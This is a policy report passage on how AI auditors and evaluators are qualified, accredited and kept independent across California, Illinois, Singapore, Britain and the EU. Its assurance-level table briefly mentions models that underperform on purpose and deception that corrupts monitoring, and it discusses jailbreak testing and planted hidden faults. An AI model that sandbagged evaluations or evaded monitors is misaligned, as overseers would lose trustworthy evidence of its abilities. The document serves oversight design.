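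Customers, insurers or government buyers could give developers a reason to seek verification by asking for an IVO's report. Removing the immunity was still right, because the immunity would have created that incentive by limiting victims' ability to recover damages. A certificate that protects its holder from liability for carelessness also attracts the developers most likely to be careless.

Designated IVOs must report every year on their methods and on changes to their governance and funding, but not on what they found. Legislators can therefore compare how IVOs work but will learn little about which methods catch problems. The law's grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading statements and lapses in cybersecurity. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the law does not penalise an IVO simply because a model it assessed later falls short, so IVOs have less reason to hide honest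 mistakes.

### Illinois requires the audit but does not vet the auditor

The Illinois law, SB 315, instead requires an audit and leaves the developer to find an auditor. It covers developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year whose models were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each developer must have a yearly audit of its compliance with the law and of its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

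The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The law also restricts financial interests between developer and auditor. It creates no body to check these requirements before the audit begins, so the developer decides whether its auditor meets them. The FRONTIER Act would use almost the same competence test for its own annual audit.

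The test is sensible for a new field because it requires experience with experts rather than past frontier audits. But it sets a low bar. A large consultancy with no safety staff of its own could argue that it passes because it once hired two specialists on contract, and the test does not measure whether those specialists did good work.

Illinois relies instead on disclosure after the audit. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also name the people involved, describe the method and the information reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Rival auditors and researchers could then point out a weak method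 if the redactions leave enough to read.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Failing to have the audit done counts as a violation. These penalties give the developer a reason to avoid an obviously unfit auditor, but not to choose the most thorough one.

Illinois will publish audit reports but keep no register of auditors, while California will register auditors but not make their reports public. California's laws could partly make up for Illinois's lack of a register, because a developer accused of hiring an incompetent auditor would have a good answer if California had designated that auditor as an IVO. Voluntary designation could then become almost mandatory in practice without either legislature voting to require it. This probably won't happen in time for the first Illinois audits, since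 California's criteria are due on the day the audit duty begins.

Connecticut and Virginia have also passed laws on IVOs. Connecticut's law, SB 5, creates a pilot programme, which is a good approach if the state publishes the IVOs' findings as well as their methods.

### Objections from industry and civil society

TechNet, a trade association, objects that each state is writing its own rules for verifiers, with Ohio considering another set, so developers could face conflicting definitions of best practice. This is a fair criticism of audit mandates but a weaker one of SB 813, which requires nothing of developers. The law also directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept reports prepared for similar requirements. AB 1405 imposes a duty on auditors rather than developers, and the paperwork is light.

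The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies, argues that California has chosen third-party audits before deciding which problems they should solve, and that companies' own impact assessments may work as well. Impact assessments are cheaper and often enough for low-risk software, but they cannot replace an outside check where the concern is that a developer might misstate its own safety. Also, neither California law requires companies to commission an audit. The BSA's stronger argument is that the clause on court evidence could make voluntary audits a practical necessity. Companies may decide that going to trial without one looks careless, even though the law creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard.

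The BSA also points out that the clause refers to standards "identified" under the law without defining them. The commission would have published such standards, but the final law tells the agency only to identify and consider existing ones when it writes criteria for IVOs, which are used to judge assessors, not AI systems. A court may therefore struggle to decide which audits the clause covers. The agency could reduce the problem by publishing a list of the standards it has identified.

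The immunity in the 2025 version of SB 813 divided civil society groups, and some of the bill's critics, including the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, supported AB 1405. Critics also objected that SB 813 gave public authority to private firms. That objection applies less to the final law, under which an IVO's opinion is not binding. The drawback is that a developer with something to hide can avoid IVOs.

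Anthropic supported both bills and accepts that they leave this gap. It told legislators that audits check a company's controls, while IVOs can examine the models themselves and "check the homework" of a developer. It called designation a "simple but important step" and said that more work was needed to make developers submit to independent evaluation. Anthropic has little to lose from this position, since it already uses outside evaluators and would benefit if its competitors had to do the same. But the position fits the California laws, which are most useful if a mandate follows.

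Finally, the BSA complains that SB 813 does not do enough to ensure that state-designated IVOs are competent. This is in some tension with its claim that any state scheme is premature, because stronger safeguards would make the scheme more demanding. The BSA would resolve this by having California rely on national and international standards and accreditation, so that the state would not need its own criteria.

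## The case for accreditation and professional standards

The Business Software Alliance prefers a system of standards and accreditation, in which legislatures can still decide when a company needs an audit but technical specialists decide who is competent to do one. Supporters argue that specialists are better judges because an official who has never tested a model has to rely on an applicant's documents, while an experienced evaluator can read the applicant's past reports and notice that nobody tried to get past the model's refusals. Specialists can also revise their requirements without waiting for a legislature, and a minister who dislikes an auditor's opinions would find it harder to remove the auditor's accreditation than to revoke a licence. Accreditation bodies already recognise one another's work across borders, so an auditor might qualify once for many countries.

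It is hard to find specialists without a stake in the outcome, because the field has only a few dozen organisations and the people who know enough to judge an evaluator mostly work for its rivals or for the developers it tests. Companies already help to write some of the criteria. The Appia Foundation writes specifications for checking AI systems, and its founding members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. According to Nemko Digital, part of a certification group that is also a member, the members write the specifications themselves. An accreditor that relied on these documents would judge auditors by standards that the audited companies helped to write.

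### The chain behind a certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body to audit it. A national accreditation body, such as the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks that the certification body is competent. BSI (2025), the British standards and certification company, announced in November 2025 that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited to certify companies against the standard. National accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, so a certificate from one country usually counts in others.

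ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), requires certifiers to show that each auditor has a university-level education, four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of AI-related work, and 24 hours of audit training. In the past five years, auditors must also have spent at least ten days on management-system audits or taken part in three.

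Team leaders must normally have taken part in three audits under ISO/IEC 42001. Few people could have met that condition when the standard came out, so until the end of 2027 team leaders may count audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard. A scheme for frontier auditors could likewise accept related experience for a limited time, so that it doesn't require experience nobody has yet.

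Other rules apply to the certifier as a firm. It may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or do their internal audits. It needs insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue, which could shut a small specialist out of auditing the largest developers. It may hire individual outside experts but may not outsource certification work to another organisation. Frontier audits will probably need several specialist firms working together, so their rules could not copy the outsourcing ban unchanged.

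*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* criticised the standard for neglecting the evidence behind an audit. The criticism is mostly fair, but the standard does have one useful rule on access. Before the audit, the certifier must ask the client what information the client will withhold as confidential. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that information, it must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead until they agree on access.

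Even a careful audit of this kind reveals little about a model's dangerous abilities, because it examines the company's management. The auditors must know about risk assessment, data quality, bias and software development, among other things, but they need not know how to draw out abilities that a model conceals or tell whether its instructions for growing a pathogen would work. A developer could follow an excellent procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release and still set the limit far too high. A company that schedules hospital appointments could hold the same certificate. The standard also requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling.

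The certificate is more relevant to the White House accord's question of whether a company's controls operate as intended. An auditor trained to check management systems could determine whether staff follow the company's rules, but would need a technical evaluator to determine whether those rules stop the model from causing harm.

### Singapore accredits the testers

Singapore has gone further towards checking the testing itself. Its AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), accredits firms that test applications built on generative AI, such as chatbots. The criteria in its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover technical competence, track record, finances, capacity to deliver, and whether a firm can do what it claims. To assess competence, the foundation compares each testing service the firm offers with published guidelines, including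 IMDA's January 2026 guide to testing applications based on large language models. Applying is free, and firms must renew after 12 months.

AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five accredited firms, announced on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had already expressed interest when the scheme was announced in May, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), so it is too early to know whether accreditation will bring new testers into the field.

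Vulcan's co-founder Alex Leung told the newspaper that many testers simply run public question sets or generic "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. He argued that proper testing has to fit the application, its data and the tools connected to it. A scheme that assesses how firms test might distinguish the two approaches, though Leung's firm gains if customers believe the scheme does.

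Accreditation covers only the kinds of testing for which a firm has shown competence. The foundation warns buyers that an assessment does not cover emergent risks, differences in how a customer deploys the system, problems with connected third-party systems, or anything that changes afterwards. These are large gaps for AI agents, which act through other systems. On the day it announced the five firms, IMDA also published a guide to testing agents. Chee (2026) explains in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the guide covers the tools an agent uses, the information it reaches and whether it stays within its permissions. The foundation could add skill in testing these areas to its requirements at annual renewal.

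One of the criteria, a commitment to do business in Singapore, has nothing to do with skill. The condition is understandable for a country trying to build an industry, but a small evaluator could not meet similar conditions in ten countries at once. A common standard would work better across countries. In April 2026 Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, which Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents as a way to make test results comparable.

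### Britain starts with people

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance, its term for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. It could certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes that firms use, such as a bias audit, or accredit the firms. It chose to begin with individuals.

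The government argued against certifying processes on the grounds that firms tailor their services to each client, best practice is still emerging, and a certificate might imply a consensus that does not exist. Certification can also be slow. Cybersecurity products typically took six months to a year to pass the Common Criteria scheme, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. The drawback of accreditation was that there were few standards to accredit anyone against. At the time, none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

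Similar doubts apply to certifying people, since an examiner also has to know what a good answer is. The government accepted that setting up a regulated profession might be premature, and asked for a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills first. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to understand AI risks, law and the sector they work in, and that firms were training auditors themselves because few practical courses existed. A code and a skills description cost little and are easy to revise, but neither gives a buyer much help in choosing an auditor now.

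In June 2026 the government set up a consortium to do the work, led by BCS, a professional body for computing. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the first year's tasks, which include the voluntary code, the skills framework and a process for registering practitioners. Two of the consortium's members, UKAS and BSI, know how qualification schemes work, but UKAS accredits certifiers and BSI sells certification, so both have an interest in how the profession takes shape. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, provides some balance.

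Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose a faster route for sensitive uses such as national infrastructure. The government's AI Security Institute would help set the requirements, and UKAS would certify the firms that met them, giving public buyers a list of suppliers. The institute has tested frontier models for three years, so it could judge technical skill better than most government departments. But accreditation would not guarantee that developers let certified firms in. Even the institute relies on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it lost its early access to new models for 17 days after the White House asked American developers to wait for US reviews.

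### Tiers and assurance levels for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes tiered accreditation for audits of frontier developers. Individuals would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). Organisations would qualify based on their accredited staff and their quality controls. People without accreditation could still do defined technical tasks, which would let newcomers gain experience. Academic researchers, who already have many of the skills, would also receive training.

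The skills an auditor needs depend on how much certainty readers want from the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with very rough costs:

| Level | Time and access | Skills needed | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly sending inputs to one system and reading outputs | Testing for dangerous abilities, basic red-teaming, interviewing staff | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
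| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; partial access to model internals, internal records and staff | Repeating the developer's tests, intensive red-teaming, detecting models that underperform on purpose, checking how staff really make decisions | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and people | Studying how models work inside, tracking the use of computing power, continuous monitoring, judging safety culture | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
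| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams and unannounced inspections | Examining chips for tampering, cryptography, proving that software behaves as specified, physical inspection | Wholly new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

Under the proposal, AAL-1 is the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Early trials of AAL-1 had taken place by January 2026. AAL-3 was estimated to be achievable in early 2027 at best and AAL-4 in late 2027, both only with heavy investment. AAL-4 resembles arms-control treaty verification and would probably need government involvement and staff with security clearances.

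Accreditation would be required only from AAL-2 upwards. Below that level, a small evaluator could still do a limited audit with ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures, so the scheme would not shut newcomers out entirely. At AAL-2 and above, one accredited lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists for the parts it could not do itself. For example, an auditor qualified under ISO/IEC 42006 could contribute to the governance work but not lead the tests for biological risk.

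A separate body would then check the auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to set standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspect their work. The AI equivalent would accredit auditors and examine their audits, and could fine auditors or revoke their credentials. It might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which is the most direct way to expose careless work. A government would have final approval of its standards. To limit capture, several governments could appoint and remove board members, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

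This body may be too large for the market it would oversee. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of the six companies that signed the White House accord would bring in about $6 million a year. A board with 20 inspectors costing $250,000 each would spend $5 million a year on inspectors alone. The PCAOB can spread its costs over thousands of listed companies, but this board could not. Governments or charities would have to pay much of the cost at first, or the board would have to start with a handful of inspectors and repeat only a few audits.

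Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce were among the many people who wrote the proposal, and all three evaluators would be natural candidates for accreditation. That does not make the design wrong, but people from other organizations should run the scheme.

### Standards written by evaluators

Some evaluators have set their own standards without waiting for an accreditor. Transluce, a nonprofit, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. On 4 December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. AEF-1 sets conditions for each evaluation instead of approving the evaluator in advance. The evaluator must be free to choose its methods and must disclose possible conflicts of interest, and its pay may not depend on the results. Readers can check whether a published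 evaluation names the evaluator and describes the scope, the access and any limits on publication. The conditions can therefore be useful before people agree on which evaluators are competent.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, argues that AEF-1's independence rules are too weak. He says the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard does not expressly bar control by a developer's competitor. He also says it does too little about family ties and donors' stakes in AI companies, and cannot stop an evaluator from going easy on a developer to be invited back. If his reading is right, AEF-1 is looser than California's AB 1405, which has a 12-month limit on former employees.

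*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also traces ties between the forum's members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism. Some of these ties are hard to avoid, because people often learn to evaluate frontier models by working for the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a compromise in which recent employees do narrow technical tasks but do not lead audits, and lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit.

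In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter would bar these evaluators from other significant commercial business with frontier developers, and asks each developer to admit several organisations with different views. Like AEF-1, these conditions work only if developers accept them.

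The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors aims to organise algorithm auditors, promote common standards and certify good practice. Accountancy also began with voluntary associations that set exams and expelled members for misconduct. But a member expelled from a voluntary AI association can keep auditing, so expulsion matters only if clients or regulators care about it.

### What red-teamers can borrow from penetration testing

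Companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. CREST, a non-profit industry body, accredits testing firms based on criteria such as their methods and handling of client data. It also examines individual testers, and its exams include practical tasks in which candidates must break into systems.

CHECK, a scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, approves firms to test government and other important systems. A qualified team leader must direct the work, and testers need security clearance. TIBER-EU, a framework from the European Central Bank, sets out how to test banks and other financial firms by attacking their live systems. One provider studies which attackers threaten the bank and how they operate, and another carries out the attack without most of the bank's staff knowing. A team at the financial authority oversees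 the exercise. The bank hires the testers, but European law requires them to have proven expertise and professional indemnity insurance, and either to be certified by an accreditation body or to follow a formal code of conduct.

Much of this could carry over to AI. Red-teamers could sit a practical exam, and those who handle dangerous material could be required to hold clearance. TIBER-EU's division of labour would suit tests for biological risk, where biosecurity experts could describe what an attacker would need from the model and red-teamers could try to extract it. Checking the firm and its staff separately would also stop a large consultancy from qualifying on its reputation and then sending beginners.

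Red-teaming an AI model takes statistical skills that a conventional hacking exam may not test. A penetration tester who reaches a protected server has shown that a flaw exists, and the owner can usually fix it and test again. An AI model, however, might give a dangerous answer only once in a thousand attempts. If attempts are independent, a red-teamer who makes 300 has about a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and even 3,000 attempts leave a 5% chance of missing the problem. Red-teamers also need to know whether an alarming answer is correct, which in biology may take a specialist.

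CREST already offers an AI credential that buyers could easily misread. In July 2026 it added an optional module called AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, and it has since accredited ten firms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The module covers how testers use AI in their own work, so it does not show that they can attack an AI model.

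### Can accreditation come before the methods settle?

Critics can fairly object that accrediting auditors before anyone agrees on how to audit will only certify paperwork. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems grow more complex. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that no sufficiently detailed and generally accepted criteria exist for frontier audits. Without such criteria, an accreditor will tend to judge auditors by what is easy to see, such as training hours, written procedures and past audits. ISO/IEC 42006 uses all three in some form, and auditors could meet its requirements without showing that they can find a fault in an AI system.

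The objection is weaker against schemes that test performance. Researchers already train models with deliberate hidden faults to test detection methods, and an accreditor could give such models to applicants. In the earlier invented example, the careful auditor catches 80% of failures and the careless one 10%. Suppose each examines five models, each with one planted fault, and must find at least three of the faults to pass. The careful auditor would pass about 94% of the time and the careless one less than 1%. Five models are enough to tell the two apart because the accreditor knows where the faults are.

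Applicants could use any method that worked, so the accreditor would not have to choose one. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and an auditor good at finding one kind of fault may miss another. Applicants would also study past tests, so the accreditor would need a steady supply of new ones. Government institutes could help write them. In July 2026 the international network of AI institutes, which includes Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States, issued guidance for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute called it the network's first best-practice document. This guidance is far from an exam, but the institutes have the technical staff to write one.

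Until such tests exist, an accreditor can still check an auditor's independence, security and record-keeping, because none of these depends on settled science. The accreditor should limit the accreditation to those matters and state on the certificate that it has not tested the auditor's ability to find dangerous behaviour. The accreditation should expire quickly, as Singapore's does, so that firms must requalify when better tests become available.

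## Qualification rules for AI assessors in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires companies to use a government-approved assessor, called a notified body, for certain high-risk products, such as systems that identify people by their faces. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models choose their own evaluators, and a voluntary code describes who is qualified. The EU therefore vets assessors most strictly for the most familiar risks. Notified bodies have long checked lifts and toys against technical standards, but there are no agreed standards yet for testing frontier models.

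### Which products need a notified body

The EU AI Act does not require an outside assessor for most high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) assesses its own system. The exceptions are biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by bodily traits or infer their emotions.

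Even the provider of a biometric system can assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the European Commission has accepted as a way of meeting the law. The provider needs a notified body if no such standards exist or if it has applied only some of them. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisor acts as the notified body.

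AI is also high-risk if it is either a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or the product itself, and EU product law requires a third party to assess that product. The assessor then checks the AI requirements as part of the ordinary product assessment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this group in July 2026. A component that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery moved out of the group and will get AI rules under its own law. The Omnibus also clarifies that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the product law allows self-assessment under harmonised standards, the manufacturer may still self-assess if it also applies standards covering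 all the AI requirements.

### From application to notification

According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 31*, a notified body must be a legal entity in a member state, with quality management, cybersecurity, confidentiality procedures and enough in-house expertise. It also needs liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. It may hire subcontractors if the provider agrees, but must be competent to judge their work. It must have permanent access to administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI, but the AI Act sets no minimum size or age for the body.

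Notified bodies must be independent of the provider whose system they assess, its competitors, and any other operator with an economic interest in the system, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 31.4*. This covers a gap that Joe Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. Notified bodies also may not do consultancy that could conflict with their judgement.

A firm applies to the notifying authority of the state where it is established. It describes the assessments it wants to do and the types of AI it can handle, and attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Without a certificate, it must supply enough evidence for the authority to verify its compliance directly. If satisfied, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the firm has a certificate and two months if it does not. The firm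 may start work if nobody objects.

The Omnibus added a list of codes that define what each body may assess. Some codes cover a product or use, such as emotion recognition, and others cover a technology, such as video processing, generative AI or AI agents. A state could therefore approve a firm to assess emotion recognition from video but not a system built on a general-purpose model. This limits the risk that a firm will use its reputation in one field to sell assessments in another.

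Bodies that already assess regulated products get an easier path. Where the product law provides for it, they can make a single application for designation under both that law and the AI Act, and reuse documents from earlier designations. They may also assess AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for AI designation by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus's introductory text describes this permission to assess AI before designation as lasting 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties for such products begin. The operative article sets only the application deadline, so the Commission should clarify whether a body can keep assessing AI while its application is pending.

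### Few designations and a later deadline

By late 2026 member states had designated few, if any, bodies for AI. There seems to be no official total, although the Act requires the Commission to publish a list. In March, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that the Dutch accreditation council had made it the first body accredited for the three kinds of biometric system. An accredited firm still needs notification before its assessments count under the Act. BSI was still working towards designation in October, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, so its new biometric service can only help customers prepare.

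Governments were also late. The rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but Germany's implementing law passed the upper house of parliament only in July 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026). Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, expected that designation procedures in its sector might not start until early 2027.

The Omnibus postponed providers' duties, on the stated grounds that the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Duties for the listed high-risk uses, including biometrics, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products moved by a year to 2 August 2028.

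The delay means that a firm considering designation would carry the costs for longer before customers need to hire it. Suppose, using invented figures, that staying designated costs €150,000 a year in staff, insurance and repeat inspections, and that each assessment earns €20,000 in profit. A firm ready for biometric work by August 2026 would spend €200,000 during the extra 16 months and need ten assessments to earn it back. DEKRA's announcement had urged manufacturers to get certified before the August 2026 deadline, which the EU then postponed.

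The delay may also shrink the market for assessments by notified bodies. If the harmonised standards arrive before December 2027, biometric providers who follow them can assess themselves. Had the duties begun in 2026 without standards, these providers would have needed a notified body. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so the delay gives providers longer to launch exempt products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

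Waiting is also risky, because providers need their certificates before the deadline. If designation took a year and an assessment six months, a firm that applied in January 2027 could not finish its first biometric assessment until mid-2028, more than six months after the deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns against counting on another postponement, since the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready.

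An established product assessor should probably apply soon, because it has clients to keep and can reuse its paperwork. A new firm interested only in biometrics can reasonably wait for the standards. But if most new firms wait, providers that cannot assess their own systems will have few assessors to choose from in late 2027.

### How the Code of Practice describes a qualified evaluator

None of these rules apply to general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT. The AI Act has separate rules for them, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things like public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and Illinois's law. The provider must evaluate and adversarially test such a model, but the Act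 does not require outsiders to do so.

That commitment comes from a code of practice published in July 2025. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Providers that do not sign must show compliance in another way, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

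A provider that signs the chapter promises to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its models, unless an exemption applies. The test for "adequately qualified" is in an appendix to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025):

- Evaluators must have "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and must also be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations".
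- They must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place".
- They must have "agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if they need access to such information".

The code also gives examples of suitable qualifications for members of evaluation teams, such as a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, having designed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. Where the field is new, experience from a neighbouring one can count. These criteria are sensible for a young profession and closer to the work of testing than those in ISO/IEC 42006.

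The developer decides whether an evaluator meets the code's qualification criteria. No authority checks the choice beforehand, and an evaluator that believes it was wrongly passed over cannot appeal under the code. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can ask the developer for its reasons afterwards.

The definition of independence is similarly loose. An evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and be free to reach its own conclusions. The definition sets no limit on how much of an evaluator's income may come from one client, and no waiting period for former employees. An evaluator that earned 60% of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent, but it is unclear whether one that earned 20% would qualify.

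The code is stronger on evaluators' working conditions. They should get enough computing power and, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations, five times as long as SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model. Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the next test.

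### When a developer may go without an outside evaluator

The code exempts a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication or have completed the full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about it to compare the two. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

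The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm, it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk), and its known design features must not suggest greater risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify. A new flagship model should rarely qualify, because developers release those models to beat the old scores. The exemption applies separately to each risk, so a model might need outside testing for cyber attacks but not for biological weapons.

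A developer may also proceed without an external evaluator if it looks for a qualified one but fails to appoint one. The code requires it to make "early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days, and to promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. A call of that length followed by an evaluation of 20 business days takes eight weeks, plus time for contracts and security checks, so a month before release is too late to start looking.

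After a failed search for an outside evaluator, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. If its own tests put a risk just below the limit it has set, it should probably assume that the true figure could be above the limit and add safeguards. The code does not specify how large this safety margin should be, so a developer could technically comply by adding very little.

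The exemption for developers that cannot find an evaluator is necessary while so few evaluators exist, because otherwise a shortage could block a safe model. But it also rewards a half-hearted search, since the code does not require a public call, set a minimum fee or make the developer publish the replies it received. A developer could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that it had found nobody. The AI Office could make this much harder by asking to see any public call, the terms offered and each refusal.

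### The AI Office's own evaluators

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, rather than rely on evaluators the developer chooses, if the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* notes that an investigation may follow an alert from the scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise the office. The panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access.

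The office's evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office can therefore appoint independent experts to do evaluations on its behalf, under rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August.

These rules give experts much better access than most private evaluators get. The Commission can demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and any access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so the provider cannot see what the testers are looking for.

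To find experts, the Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest that includes the selection criteria, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the service through a tender. It may keep a standing list from a call and appoint people from it without another competition. The rules do not specify how often this list must reopen. If it stayed closed for years, it would shut out new evaluators, as closed framework agreements do.

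When judging independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts must also declare their interests, protect confidential information and stay independent throughout.

A provider may object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. This high bar is useful because providers have an incentive to challenge experts who are finding problems. The rules include no provision for hearing the expert before the Commission ends an appointment.

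The AI Office also put out a tender for help with building tests, worth €9,080,000 in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social risks. According to the notice in the European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the contractors model how harm could occur and build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. Keeping the tools private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the tests.

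Eligibility follows the EU's own financial rules. These resemble the procurement directive and, like it, cap turnover requirements. Small bidders can meet the requirements by pooling resources in a group. SecureBio won work on the first lot as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI, whose partners include SaferAI and GovAI (SecureBio, 2026).

### One small non-profit and five ways in

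Consider a non-profit in an EU country that is three years old, has 15 staff and tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. It has done paid work for two developers in the past year.

| Route | Who decides | Could it enter? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Its home state | Very unlikely | Its expertise is in the wrong field; it would also need permanent legal and administrative staff and insurance |
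| Supplier of test evidence to a notified body | The notified body | Yes, if it learned to test regulated products | Quality procedures that the body accepts |
| Evaluator under the code | The developer | Yes | The developer may prefer someone else |
| Expert for the AI Office | The Commission | Possibly | Its recent contracts with developers |
| AI Office tender | The Commission | Yes, as part of a group | Too little financial capacity to bid alone |

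Neither its age nor its size would formally exclude the non-profit from becoming a notified body. The larger problem is that notified bodies do not test general-purpose models for weapons knowledge, because the Act does not assign them that work. To be designated, the non-profit would first have to learn to assess biometric systems or regulated products, because the codes for generative AI can only supplement a designation in one of those fields.

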